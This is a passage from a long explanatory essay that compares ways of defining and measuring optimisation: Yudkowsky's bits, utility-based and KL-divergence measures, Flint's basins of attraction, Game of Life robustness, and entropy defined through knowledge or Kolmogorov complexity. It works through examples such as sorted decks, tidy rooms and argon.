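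Trials without the process can also establish only a limited number of bits in practice. If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, we can say with about 95% confidence that its chance is below 3/*n*. So if the builder runs 2,048 trials without the robot and never finds the room tidy, she can conclude with that confidence that the robot's success represents at least 9.4 bits. A trillion shuffles that never produce a sorted deck would establish only about 38 of the sorting program's 225.6 bits, and nobody could run enough shuffles to check the full figure.

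### Six conditions on a measure

Perhaps the trouble with certainty belongs to Yudkowsky's formula rather than to the comparison itself. In August 2023 mattmacdermott and a co-author, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, published a sequel in which they looked for a better formula, one that would use utilities instead of a bare ranking. They began by writing down what it should be like. The score would depend on the baseline, on the distribution over outcomes that an action produces, and on a utility function. They asked for six things:

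- Continuity: small changes in any of these inputs should make only small changes in the score.
- Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number should leave the score alone.
- Invariance under translation: adding the same number to all the utilities should also leave it alone.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that does exactly as well on average as the baseline should score 0.
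- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility should always score higher.
- Convex-linearity: if we choose between two actions at random, our score should be the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

They also had an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". They meant that it should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, and that it shouldn't be brittle like their earlier attempt, where an imaginary catastrophe could wipe out a process's score.

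The invariance conditions are needed because utilities have no natural zero or unit. For example, a measure that Altair tentatively suggested in 2012, and that the two authors adapted to their setting, divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline's expected utility. Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time. If an untidy room is worth 0 and a tidy one 1, the robot scores about 2,027. If we call them 1 and 2, which expresses the same preferences, it scores about 0.99.

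Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over an action's possible outcomes, satisfies both invariance conditions and convex-linearity but fails the other three conditions. In the paper's example, three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely under the baseline. One action always produces the middle outcome, and another is equally likely to produce the worst or the best. The table gives the scores for these two actions and for a third option, leaving the baseline as it is.

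| Action | Expected utility | Average score on Yudkowsky's measure, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 |
| Leave the baseline as it is | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Worst or best, with equal chances | 2 | 0.79 |

The order of the scores is the reverse of the order of the expected utilities. Doing nothing scores 0.72 bits, and gambling scores more, even though it is worse on average. This happens because the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, which isn't enough to determine that the gamble is a bad one.

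A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested a correction for the score given to doing nothing. We calculate the average score twice, once with the usual baseline and once with the action's own distribution as the baseline, and subtract the second from the first. The second average is what the process scores for someone who forecasts it correctly, so the result is the gap between the two observers' scores in Baker's puzzle. The result is 0 when the action changes nothing. For a robot that succeeds 99% of the time in the builder's room, it is 10.89 − 0.01, or about 10.9 bits. But it still becomes infinite when the builder is certain that the room would have stayed untidy.

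### Why the conditions lead back to expected utility

The paper then proves that its six conditions allow almost no new measures. Its first proposition is that a measure satisfies all six if and only if it is the expected value, under the action, of some version of the original utility function, shifted so that the baseline's expected value is zero.

The proof is short. Convex-linearity means that the score of an action is an average of scores for individual outcomes, so there must be some function that assigns a number to each outcome. Strict monotonicity means that this function ranks every gamble in the same order as the utility function does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. The condition about unchanged expected utility then fixes the zero. What remains is

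score = *a* × (expected utility with the action − expected utility of the baseline)

where *a* is a positive number that sets the unit. It can depend on the baseline and the utility function, and the authors concede that a clever choice of *a* might still turn up something interesting. They take the result as moderately strong evidence that nothing will.

These measures can give finite scores even when the observer is certain what would have happened without the process. One of them, proposed by a commenter on the earlier post, divides the gain in expected utility by the largest possible gain, so a perfect result scores 1. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time scores about 0.99 if the builder's baseline chance of a tidy room is 1/2048, and exactly 0.99 if she is certain that the room would have stayed untidy. The infinite scores therefore come from taking the logarithm of a probability, and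 comparing expected utilities can avoid them. However, the commenter's measure is undefined if the room would certainly have been tidy anyway, because no gain was possible and the formula divides by zero.

But it is doubtful whether this still measures optimisation. Another commenter compared taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity implies that the robbery involves less optimisation, although it may be much harder to pull off. The reply was that we might want to give credit only for useful optimisation, and might not be impressed by a difficult robbery that makes little money. That is reasonable, but Yudkowsky's bits were supposed to measure how small a target a process has hit, and a sorted deck is an equally small target however little anyone cares about cards.

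### Garrabrant's measure

If the six conditions together are too strong, one must be dropped. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, suggested a measure that drops convex-linearity and keeps the other five. He starts with disturbance, which is how much an action changes the world, whether or not anybody likes the change. He defines the amount of optimisation as the least disturbance that would have been enough to achieve an outcome at least this good. If the robot also rearranges the bookshelves, and nobody cares about their order, the disturbance increases but the optimisation does not.

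The two authors measure disturbance with KL divergence, though they say that other choices are possible. The KL divergence from a distribution *p* to a distribution *q* is

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = the sum over all outcomes *x* of *p*(*x*) × log₂ (*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*))

The divergence D(*p* ‖ *q*) is 0 when *p* and *q* are the same distribution. For an action that improves on the baseline *p*, Garrabrant's score is the smallest value of D(*p* ‖ *q*) over all distributions *q* with at least the action's expected utility. For an action that makes things worse, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline's expected utility.

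The authors don't apply this to the robot, but we can do the calculation. Suppose again that the robot succeeds 99% of the time and that the baseline chance of a tidy room is 1/2048. With only two outcomes, the nearest distribution that does as well as the robot is the robot's own, so the score is

(2047/2048) × log₂ ((2047/2048) ÷ 0.01) + (1/2048) × log₂ ((1/2048) ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6.6 bits

Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.99 × 11, or about 10.9 bits. These further calculations show that the two measures change very differently as the robot's reliability changes.

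| Chance that the robot succeeds | Yudkowsky's measure, in bits | Garrabrant's measure, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 99.99% | 11.0 | 13.3 |
| Certain | 11.0 | Infinite |

This is because Garrabrant's formula weights each outcome by its baseline probability, and in the baseline the room is almost always untidy. The score therefore comes almost entirely from how improbable the robot makes an untidy room. That probability is one in a hundred, and minus its base-2 logarithm is 6.64. Yudkowsky's measure gives how surprising a tidy room would be if there were no robot, whereas Garrabrant's in effect gives how surprising it would be, given the robot, to find the room as it would have been without it.

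This removes the infinite score for a builder who is certain that the room would have stayed untidy. If the robot's chance of success stays at 99% and the baseline chance of a tidy room falls from 1/2048 to 1/2²⁰, Yudkowsky's measure rises from 10.9 to 19.8 bits, but Garrabrant's stays at about 6.6, even when the baseline chance is zero. However, a robot that is certain to succeed now scores infinity, whether the room was almost sure to stay untidy or had a fair chance of being tidy anyway. On this measure, somebody who learns that a process never fails should think it a greater optimiser, which is the opposite of what troubled Baker.

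If only perfect order counts, a program that sorts a shuffled deck 99% of the time also scores about 6.6 bits on Garrabrant's measure, because it too fails one time in a hundred. Yudkowsky's measure gives 223.3 bits for the deck and 10.9 for the room. Most people would find a sorted deck far more remarkable than a tidy room, but Garrabrant's measure doesn't reflect this difference once the baseline chance of success is small.

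Much of this depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If we swap the two distributions, the robot scores 10.8 bits instead of 6.6, and the score no longer levels off as the baseline chance falls. Garrabrant's measure also fails for some kinds of certainty about the baseline. If the builder is sure that the room would have been tidy without the robot, then a robot that works 99% of the time adds a 1% chance of a mess, and its score is minus infinity.

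### Baselines in two recent definitions

More recently, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also modelled the world without the process separately, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They wanted to distinguish an AI agent that does real harm from one that merely falls short of the best possible result. To a standard model, in which each action has a table of probabilities for the next state of the world, they add a table for what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The expected value of this no-agent future is their baseline, and any agent that does worse is detrimental. To distinguish minor harm, such as a knocked-over vase, from a catastrophe, they also consider a very simple future unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which the state of the world is random at every step. How catastrophic an agent is depends on how far it moves the expected value from the baseline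 towards the value of this simple future.

This is why knowing the agent well doesn't matter. What the agent will do and what would happen without it are in different parts of the model, and learning everything about the first need not change the second. Marklund and colleagues ask whose uncertainty their probabilities express, and choose the designer's. They assess performance before she has deliberated about the design, so they include uncertainty that she could remove just by thinking for longer. If a programmer later works out exactly where her algorithm will end up, its score doesn't change, but only because the definition uses a particular person's uncertainty at a particular time.

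The other definition has a similar structure. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as something that takes a target, an initial distribution over states of the world and an amount of optimising power, and returns a new distribution. With zero power, it returns the initial distribution unchanged. As the power grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states close to the best. The power is an input here, rather than something calculated from the results. In one of the paper's examples, any power above zero leads straight to a best state, so a tiny amount has the same effect as a huge one.

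Their other example, the Boltzmann optimiser, is more useful for comparison. It multiplies the probability of each state by *e* to the power of *k* times its value, where *k* is the optimising power, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a tidy room is worth 1 and an untidy one 0, this multiplies the odds of a tidy room by *e*ᵏ. The builder's baseline odds are 1 to 2,047 and the robot's are 99 to 1, so the odds have to double about 17.6 times. That is roughly the 11 bits for how rare a tidy room was to begin with plus the 6.6 bits for how rare failure has become, so this figure combines what Yudkowsky's and Garrabrant's measures give separately.

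It also breaks down for a builder who is certain that the room would have stayed untidy, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. Cross and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the initial distribution to give every state a nonzero probability.

The two definitions use different kinds of baseline. Cross and colleagues compare the outcome with the world as it is before the optimiser acts, while Marklund and colleagues compare it with how the world would go on without the agent, including what people would continue to do. For a robot that keeps a tidy room tidy while children play in it, the first comparison shows no improvement and the second may show a large one. With either kind, we have to supply the baseline before any of these formulas can give a score, and none of them includes a way of finding it.

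## The view that optimisation is convergence from many starting states

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without a baseline. In it, an optimising system is a physical system that tends to end up in a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint treats the optimiser and the thing being optimised as one system. If he is right, step (1) of the puzzle is wrong.

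One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with an estimate *x* and repeatedly moves it a short way down the slope of (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is √2:

new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

If the estimate starts at 1, the first step raises it to 1.004, and later steps gradually raise it until it is as close to √2 as the computer's precision allows. If someone changes the estimate to 3 halfway through, the next steps bring it back down, and the program prints the same answer. Most programs would crash or print something wrong if someone overwrote one of their variables while they were running.

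Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, which isn't quite right. Starting points between 0 and about 15.9 lead to √2, but from −1 the program goes to −√2, from 0 it doesn't move, and from 30 each step takes the estimate further away until the program crashes. This mistake rather helps his case, because what the program does from 30 didn't depend on what he expected, and anyone can check it by running the code.

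His other main example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If a visitor removes a wall during the night, the builders replace it in the morning, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it. If the visitor scrambles every atom in the chamber, no builders are left to build the house. Rolling billiard balls are different, because moving one changes where they come to rest. A satellite is different too, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

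On this view, whether a system optimises doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. We can predict a satellite's path very accurately, and most of us can't predict where billiard balls will stop, but neither is an optimising system, because neither gets back on course after a disturbance. Mini's asteroid doesn't optimise either, whether or not the observer is an astronomer, because a small push years earlier would have made it miss and nothing would have corrected for the push. People can still disagree about how large a basin is, but then at least one of them is mistaken, whereas the observers of the sorting program could all be right.

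Demski's *Vingean Agency* (2022) places Flint's definition, in a parenthesis, at the opposite end of the spectrum from Vingean agency. At that end, we know everything about the whole system and can predict its path through time. This knowledge makes the definition easiest to apply, but a system can meet the definition without anyone having it. For example, felled trees sprouted new trunks long before anyone had heard of cells. The basin of attraction also remains for an observer who knows everything, whereas Vingean agency disappears.

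Trees also help with Baker's worry that the programmer did all the optimising when she wrote the code. Flint argues that natural selection may explain where a tree's seed came from, but it doesn't drive that tree towards its full height. Similarly, the programmer explains why the sorting program exists, but she may not be doing anything when it sorts the deck.

### Counting the starting orders

The sorting program takes all 52! orders of the deck to a single order. Flint doesn't give a formula for how much a system converges, but an obvious one is to compare the number of states in the basin with the number in the target:

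log₂ (starting states ÷ target states) = log₂ (52! ÷ 1) ≈ 225.6 bits

The weak program, whose target is any order with the right top four cards, scores 22.6 bits.

Yudkowsky's measure gives the same scores with a uniform baseline, because the two formulas divide the same two numbers when the basin includes every possible state and the target includes every state at least as good as the result. But on this reading, the 225.6 bits describe how many different starting states the program brings to the same place, rather than anyone's ignorance or what chance would have done. Reading the program's code doesn't change that number.

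Looking at the cards doesn't change the figure either. Counting starting states gives 225.6 bits even if the deck was already in order, because the count includes every order the program could have handled, not just the one it was given.

However, the calculation counts every starting order equally. Suppose half the decks people feed to the program are new and already sorted. If we weight each order by how often it turns up, the sorted order alone has at least half of the total weight, and the score falls to 1 bit or less. The higher figure describes what the program can do, and the lower one describes how much it does for the decks it actually gets. Both are worth knowing, so we need a reason to prefer the equal count, and we can't find one in the program itself.

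### One path up an ordering

Altair's version keeps the idea of a system moving through its possible states, but doesn't need a basin. He starts with a dynamical system, which is a set of states together with a rule that determines which state follows each one. Since the rule is deterministic, every state has exactly one future, called its trajectory. Optimisation occurs when the state moves up an ordering along this trajectory, and the amount of optimisation between an earlier and a later state is

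log₂ (share of states at least as good as the earlier one ÷ share at least as good as the later one)

If a deck starts with its top four cards in place and ends up sorted, it moves from 22.6 bits to 225.6, so the run scores about 203 bits. A run on an already sorted deck scores 0, and a run that leaves a deck in a worse order scores less than 0. An ordering also lets us give credit for partial progress, whereas Flint's target set is all or nothing.

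A single trajectory can't show whether the system would have done equally well from a different starting state. Suppose that a fixed sequence of cuts and shuffles happens to sort one particular deck perfectly. On Altair's formula, this run may score the full 225.6 bits. But the same sequence would leave every other starting order unsorted, so only one starting state leads to the target, and the count of starting states gives log₂ (1 ÷ 1) = 0. The count seems right here. It also gives some protection against choosing the target after seeing the result, because the fixed shuffle never sends two orders to the same place and so scores 0 whichever set of orders we call the target. Altair knows that someone could call whatever path a system followed an ascent, and he has tried to deal with this separately.

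His formula also allows the shares to come from any probability distribution over states, so the result can again depend on what the observer knows. He imagines sending probes to a cloudy planet, where they roll away from their landing sites and gather in clusters. This would surprise someone who expected them to stay where they landed, but not someone who knew that the planet was covered in craters. Altair accepts that the more we assume we know about a system, the less surprising its outcome will be, and that the right distribution depends on which expectation we want to measure against. So his version avoids the puzzle only if something other than the observer's knowledge determines the distribution, as equal counting does.

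### A world with nothing hidden

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) makes Flint's ideas precise in Conway's Game of Life, the grid that Dennett used for his chess player. Nothing on the board is hidden, so the board would contain no optimisation if optimisation depended on uncertainty.

Nothing in Life marks where an agent ends and its environment begins. Krakovna and Kumar therefore treat both as patterns of live and dead cells, and define an operation that places one in the other. The environment is called the context. They call a set of boards a property, and it plays the part of Flint's target. The definition is then:

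A pattern *p* is robust for a property *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every context in *C*, the board with *p* placed in it eventually reaches a state in *P*.

The basin of attraction is the largest set *C* for which this is true.

The best example for this view is the eater, a small pattern that can destroy a glider, which is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the board. If an eater starts on a board with only gliders coming towards it along the right path, it will eventually be alone. Proponents of this view therefore compare it to a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. A glider is more like a satellite, since it doesn't return to its path after a collision.

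The set of contexts also covers disturbances. To test whether the eater can survive a collision at tick 100, we can start with a board on which a glider is already on course to arrive then, instead of interrupting the game. This helps answer the objection that Flint's definition is suspicious because it relies on disturbances that may never happen. Many of them are other starting boards, although some interventions from outside probably can't take this form. A reviewer of Flint's essay went further and called his condition about disturbances redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will still reach the target.

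A small calculation shows the kind of fact this is. A square of nine cells can be filled in 512 ways. In 46 of them at most two cells are live, and if the rest of the board is dead, the whole board will be empty after one tick. So at least 46 starting states lead to one, which is 5.5 bits of convergence, and nobody who knows the rule can reasonably dispute it. (Life can merge different boards like this, but classical mechanics conserves the volume of any set of exact states, so physical systems converge only in the variables we choose to follow.)

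Krakovna and Kumar first classified the empty board as an optimising system because it recovers from stray cells. They withdrew the example after noticing that stray cells also die in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify. They also left open how to measure the size of a set of contexts or of a property. They considered counting the boards, counting the live cells, and using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A commenter suggested giving every board equal weight and taking the logarithm of the count, which is what we did with the deck.

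### The ball and the bottle cap

Flint accepts that the ball in the valley is optimising, odd as that may sound, but only weakly. The ball will still reach the bottom if we move it or change its speed, but not if we put a barrier in its way. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so adding the robot makes the system a stronger optimiser. The robot also has what Flint calls retargetability, because changing a few cells of its memory can give it a different goal, whereas no tiny change to the ball will send it somewhere else.

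This gives us the condition that Demski's suggestion about perspectives lacked. Ants and pinballs can both have Vingean agency for a sufficiently naive observer. But however much the observer knows, the ants will often find another route to the food if we block the usual one, while a ball behind a barrier stays there.

The reviewer thought the definition still left out learning, which they considered essential to agents. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Unless the definition required learning, the reviewer argued, we would have to put bacteria and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI. Altair answers that optimisation is the broader category and agents are a special case of it. This seems a good enough reason to count the ball as a case of optimisation, as long as nobody treats it as an agent.

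Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) raises a different problem, which is whether reliably producing an effect is enough to make something an optimiser. Filan criticises definitions on which a system optimises something if that thing does much better than it would with the system absent or behaving at random. A bottle cap meets these definitions, because water is far more likely to stay in the bottle than if the cap were missing or loose. But Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

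Flint replies that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. Our formula therefore gives zero bits. A critic objected that Flint had chosen a convenient basin and could have included states with some of the water outside. But the cap would still not qualify as an optimiser because, as Flint also points out, a molecule of water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. An ordinary cap also differs from the superintelligent one that a commenter imagined, which has manufacturing arms, is determined to stay on its bottle, and would presumably put itself back if someone removed it.

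Comparing the world with and without a process can also miss optimisation, as Filan argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The name refers to thought experiments in which someone is responsible for an action they couldn't have avoided. Suppose a second program will sort the deck if the first one doesn't. Removing the first program wouldn't change the result, so the comparison attributes no optimisation to it, even though it brings 52! orders to one.

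Filan's other example is his liver. It would be absurd to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance, even though he couldn't earn money without it and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make the balance much higher. Flint says that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, but that we can't expect an answer if we ask which part is doing the optimising. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

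This avoids the absurd answer but doesn't give Filan what he wanted. He was worried that people might write software containing an optimiser without realising it, and hoped for a definition they could check against the source code before running it. He had already rejected definitions based on prediction, because they fail once we have the code and can compute what it will do. Baker made the same objection five years later. Flint's definition avoids this problem, and for a sorting program we can sometimes prove from the code that every starting order leads to the right one. But it describes what the whole system does, and Filan wanted a definition that referred to the mechanism. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had found one.

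### Interests and knowledge

Flint requires the target to be smaller than the basin, so we need a way to measure their sizes. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that a square root program can converge to a neighbourhood of the answer that contains infinitely many points, as many as the whole set of positive numbers. We can measure lengths instead of counting points, but then the score depends on the scale. Suppose the estimate starts between 1 and 10 and ends within 0.001 of √2. On an ordinary scale, the range shrinks by a factor of 4,500, or 12.1 bits. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 is as far as going from 5 to 10, it shrinks by a factor of about 1,628, or 10.7 bits. Two people who know everything about the program could still give it different scores because they chose different scales.

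The choice of variables and target affects the score even for a finite system such as the deck. The scores below are all for the same perfect sorter and weight all starting states equally.

| What we record | Target | Score, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The full order | The one sorted order | 225.6 |
| The full order | Each suit together, in any arrangement | 90.9 |
| Which cards are red and which are black | The colour pattern of a sorted deck | 48.8 |
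| The full order | Any order at all | 0 |

These differences come from what people are interested in, not from what they know. A bridge player who only wants the suits together may understand the program as well as its author does. Learning more about how it works would give her no reason to change her target, and if she tells the author her target, they will agree on 90.9 bits. Such differences damage step (4) much less than Baker's problem did. We don't usually deny that a car has a definite fuel consumption just because one driver asks about motorways and another about towns.

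The same goes for the choice of disturbances, up to a point. Flint's example is a self-driving car that can recover if someone moves it to a different position on the road, but not if someone alters critical parts of its computer's memory. Adding a robot to the valley helps the ball over barriers, but it also adds new ways to fail, since a tiny change to the robot's code could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. So we may not be able to say which system is more robust until we specify which disturbances matter. We also have to specify a time period, because even the builders and their house will decay into gas if left long enough in a sealed chamber.

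The measure depends on the observer's knowledge again if we weight disturbances or starting states by how likely they are. Someone who has seen the unsorted deck would then put nearly all the weight on one unsorted order and almost none on the target. As they grew more certain, the program's score would again rise without limit, even though neither the program nor the basin had changed.

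## The view that optimisation is a fall in description length, and the comparison with entropy

Physicists have long faced a similar puzzle about entropy, which tends to increase in an isolated system according to the second law of thermodynamics. Liquid water has more entropy than the ice it came from. But the physicist E. T. Jaynes defended an influential interpretation on which entropy measures how little an observer knows about a system's exact state. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought this implied that "ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain of their state", which seems wrong.

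One response is to accept that entropy depends on knowledge but argue that it is still physical. Altair preferred to look for a kind of entropy that belongs to the state itself, and he proposed measuring optimisation by how much simpler a system becomes to describe.

### Jaynes and the two kinds of argon

The microstate of a gas is the exact position and velocity of every particle in it. We usually know only a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and a vast number of microstates would produce the same values. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy is

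entropy = *k* × ln *W*

where *W* is the volume that these microstates occupy in the space of all possible ones, and Boltzmann's constant *k* converts the logarithm into physical units.

A microstate doesn't determine *W*, because it belongs to many different sets. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) raises the same difficulty for the probabilistic version of entropy. Every classical system has a definite microstate, even if nobody knows it, but no system comes with a probability distribution. We might choose one that represents an observer's beliefs or the procedure used to prepare the system. This problem is very similar to the one with the baseline.

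Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, accepted that a physical system has an entropy only relative to the quantities we choose to measure and control. For example, experimenters who work with the temperature and pressure of a Rochelle salt crystal will find a different entropy from those who work with its temperature, strain and electric polarisation.

A thought experiment in Jaynes (1992), *The Gibbs Paradox*, shows that such differences have consequences. Suppose there are two kinds of argon, identical except that only one dissolves in whifnium, an undiscovered element. By chance, a container has one kind on the left of a partition and the other on the right. When physicists remove the partition, they say that argon has mixed with argon and the entropy hasn't changed, and every measurement they can make agrees.

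A century later, their successors can use whifnium to make a piston that lets only one kind of argon through, and another new element to make a piston that lets only the other kind through. The gases now push the pistons apart as they mix. With one mole of gas in equal halves at 300 kelvin, this yields about 1.7 kilojoules of work, as we would expect if mixing the gases increases their entropy. So the later physicists say that mixing increases the entropy even without the pistons, although every atom might follow exactly the same path as in the earlier experiment.

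An observer who had never heard of whifnium would see the pistons turn heat entirely into work, in apparent violation of the second law. Somebody who knew of a further division within one kind of argon could show the later physicists the same apparent violation. Jaynes concluded that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. His version of the second law is only that nobody can reliably reduce entropy by manipulating the quantities they have chosen to work with.

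Our uncertainty doesn't cause the ice to melt. Jaynes's 1965 paper explains the second law by considering all the microstates compatible with what an experimenter measures at the start. The laws of motion carry each of them to a later microstate, and their total volume stays the same. If the experiment is to give the same large-scale result every time, all of these later microstates must be compatible with that result, so the microstates compatible with the result must fill at least as large a volume as the initial ones. Meltwater in a warm room therefore won't reliably turn back into ice, whatever anyone believes. The ice would still melt if an observer knew the exact microstate of the ice and the room and could calculate without limit, even though that observer would never become less certain about the microstate.

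### What a bit of knowledge is worth

Jaynes argued that the work we can extract from a system depends on what we know about it, which he called "not a paradox, but a platitude". He remarked that the number of fish you catch is an objective fact, but it depends on how much you know about fish.

The physicist Leo Szilard devised the simplest example. A box at temperature *T* contains a single molecule, and we slide a partition into the middle. If we know which half the molecule is in, we can let it push the partition into the empty half like a piston, while the surroundings supply heat to keep the temperature constant. As the space open to the molecule doubles, it does this much work:

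work = *kT* × ln 2

At 300 kelvin, *kT* ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Someone who doesn't know where the molecule is can't tell which way to let the partition move, so one bit of knowledge lets them extract that much work. The argon yields the same amount per atom.

Szilard was responding to James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon, which seems to violate the second law by sorting molecules. As Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) explain in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Szilard realised that anything that tidies a system must process information about it, and that the second law still holds once we include that information. In his engine, the observer has to record which half the molecule is in, and she must eventually clear the record to keep using the engine. By Rolf Landauer's principle, resetting a bit of memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 releases at least *kT* ln 2 of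 heat, so she gains nothing overall.

This is the best precedent for the observer-relative view of optimisation, because it shows that a quantity can be relative to someone's knowledge and still be physical. But a difference between two observers' scores has to correspond to a difference in what they can do. For the sorting program, we can check this by comparing the entropy each observer assigns to the order of the cards before and after it runs.

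| Observer | Before, in bits | After, in bits | Fall, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the program does nothing, and hasn't seen the cards | 225.6 | 225.6 | 0 |
| Has read the code, but hasn't seen the cards | 225.6 | 0 | 225.6 |
| Has read the code and seen the shuffled deck | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This partly reverses Baker's puzzle. Someone who understands the program credits it with all 225.6 bits, because it turns a deck she couldn't have described into one that she can. She could now use the deck as a blank memory, which could yield 225.6 × *kT* ln 2 of work. That is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, less than a ten-trillionth of the energy needed to lift a single card by a millimetre. The score drops to zero if she looks at the cards first, so step (4) of the puzzle is still false on this measure.

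### The entropy of a single state

Altair told the commenter that an ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water. The molecules in ice repeat a pattern, so a shorter program can output a description of them. Altair considered this a fact about the ice and not about our beliefs, though it does let us predict much of the ice after observing a small part. He suggested that a system is objectively optimised if its complexity falls, and said he was still working through the mathematics.

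Physicists had already used this idea to define entropy. Charles Bennett proposed that the entropy of an individual state is its Kolmogorov complexity. Wojciech Zurek added a term for ignorance, so that an observer's total is the complexity of her measurements plus whatever uncertainty they leave. Péter Gács removed the observer again by dividing the possible states into fixed cells and defining

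entropy of a state = complexity of its cell + log₂ (volume of the cell)

Ebtekar and Hutter build on Gács's definition to prove a version of the second law in which the entropy of a single state may fall, but a large fall is extremely unlikely. Most states that fit a simple large-scale description have an entropy close to the Boltzmann entropy. A state with a pattern that the description leaves out can have a lower entropy.

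One of their examples is a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The robot can then do either a full charge's worth of work or none, depending on the entropy of the actual state, but a calculation from probabilities implies that it can do about half a charge's worth. They also object to giving a complicated state zero entropy just because somebody knows it. The knowledge must be stored in a brain or some other memory, so they count the memory as part of the system.

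Jaynes would have disliked this definition, since he wrote in 1992 that attempts to find an entropy that belongs to the microstate had "never succeeded and never ceased". In his argon example, if the cells record which kind of argon each atom is, the separated gases have a simple description and the mixed gases need about one extra bit per atom. Mixing then raises the entropy whether or not anybody has heard of whifnium, but it doesn't if the cells leave out the kind of argon. The new definition removes the need to choose a probability distribution, but we still have to choose what counts as a difference between two states.

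### Describing a deck

A typical order of the deck needs a program of about 225.6 bits, because there are fewer short programs than orders. Once we fix a numbering of the orders, at most one order in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than this. The sorted order needs only a short program that lists each suit from ace to king. On Altair's proposal, sorting a typical deck therefore counts as somewhat less than 225.6 bits of optimisation, whether or not anyone has read the sorting code or seen the cards.

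The description length of a sorted deck depends on the reference machine, the computer on which the programs run. In Python, a program of 17 characters prints the numbers 0 to 51 in order, which can stand for the sorted cards. At eight bits per character, that is 136 bits, but another language might need only twenty. We could also build a machine with a single instruction for printing one particular jumbled order, which would then be the simplest order. An object's complexity can differ between two machines by at most the length of a program that makes one imitate the other, but for a deck of cards that length may exceed the whole quantity we are trying to measure.

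The choice of computer matters far less for ice. Ebtekar and Hutter take the pessimistic case of two computers that need 12 gibibytes, about 10¹¹ bits, to imitate each other. Melting a ten-gram ice cube adds about 1.3 × 10²⁴ bits of entropy, more than ten trillion times as much. They hope to show that the laws of nature rule out rigged machines, since a microscopic processor would have no room for a hidden store of data, but they haven't yet made this argument rigorous.

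Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every object. The length of any program that outputs an object is an upper bound on that object's complexity. But we can't prove that an object has a very high complexity. If we could, a short program could search through proofs until it found such an object and then print it, so the object would have a short description. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that an entropy without this limitation couldn't obey the second law. A short program could find a state with provably high entropy, and could then be used to erase an existing copy of that state reversibly, which would reduce the entropy without any compensating increase.

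So we can prove that the sorted deck is simple, but not that the shuffled one was complex. If we know that the shuffle was fair, the shuffled order was very probably complex. But this relies on a probability distribution, even if it now describes the shuffle and not somebody's beliefs. If a computer shuffled the deck using a random starting number of 32 bits, it could have produced only about 4.3 billion different orders. Each of these can be generated by a program consisting of the shuffling code and the starting number, so sorting the deck may hardly simplify it, even though the cards would look just as disordered as after a fair shuffle.

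### Why the whole world can't be simplified

The known laws of physics appear to be reversible at the most detailed level, so the exact state of a closed system determines its past as well as its future. This severely limits how much simpler such a system can become. Suppose that it goes from state *x* to state *y* in *t* steps, and write *K* for Kolmogorov complexity. We can output *x* by taking the shortest program for *y* and then running the laws backwards for *t* steps. The shortest program for *x* can't be longer than this, so

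*K*(*x*) ≤ *K*(*y*) + *K*(laws) + *K*(*t*) + a constant

where the constant covers the instructions for combining the pieces. Rearranging gives

*K*(*x*) − *K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(laws) + *K*(*t*) + a constant

The left-hand side is how much the complexity falls, and the right-hand side hardly grows with time. The universe is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times old (a Planck time is a tiny unit derived from the fundamental constants). Writing this number takes 203 binary digits, plus a few more bits to mark where it ends. So if the laws fit into a short program, the exact state of a closed universe could not have become much simpler over its history.

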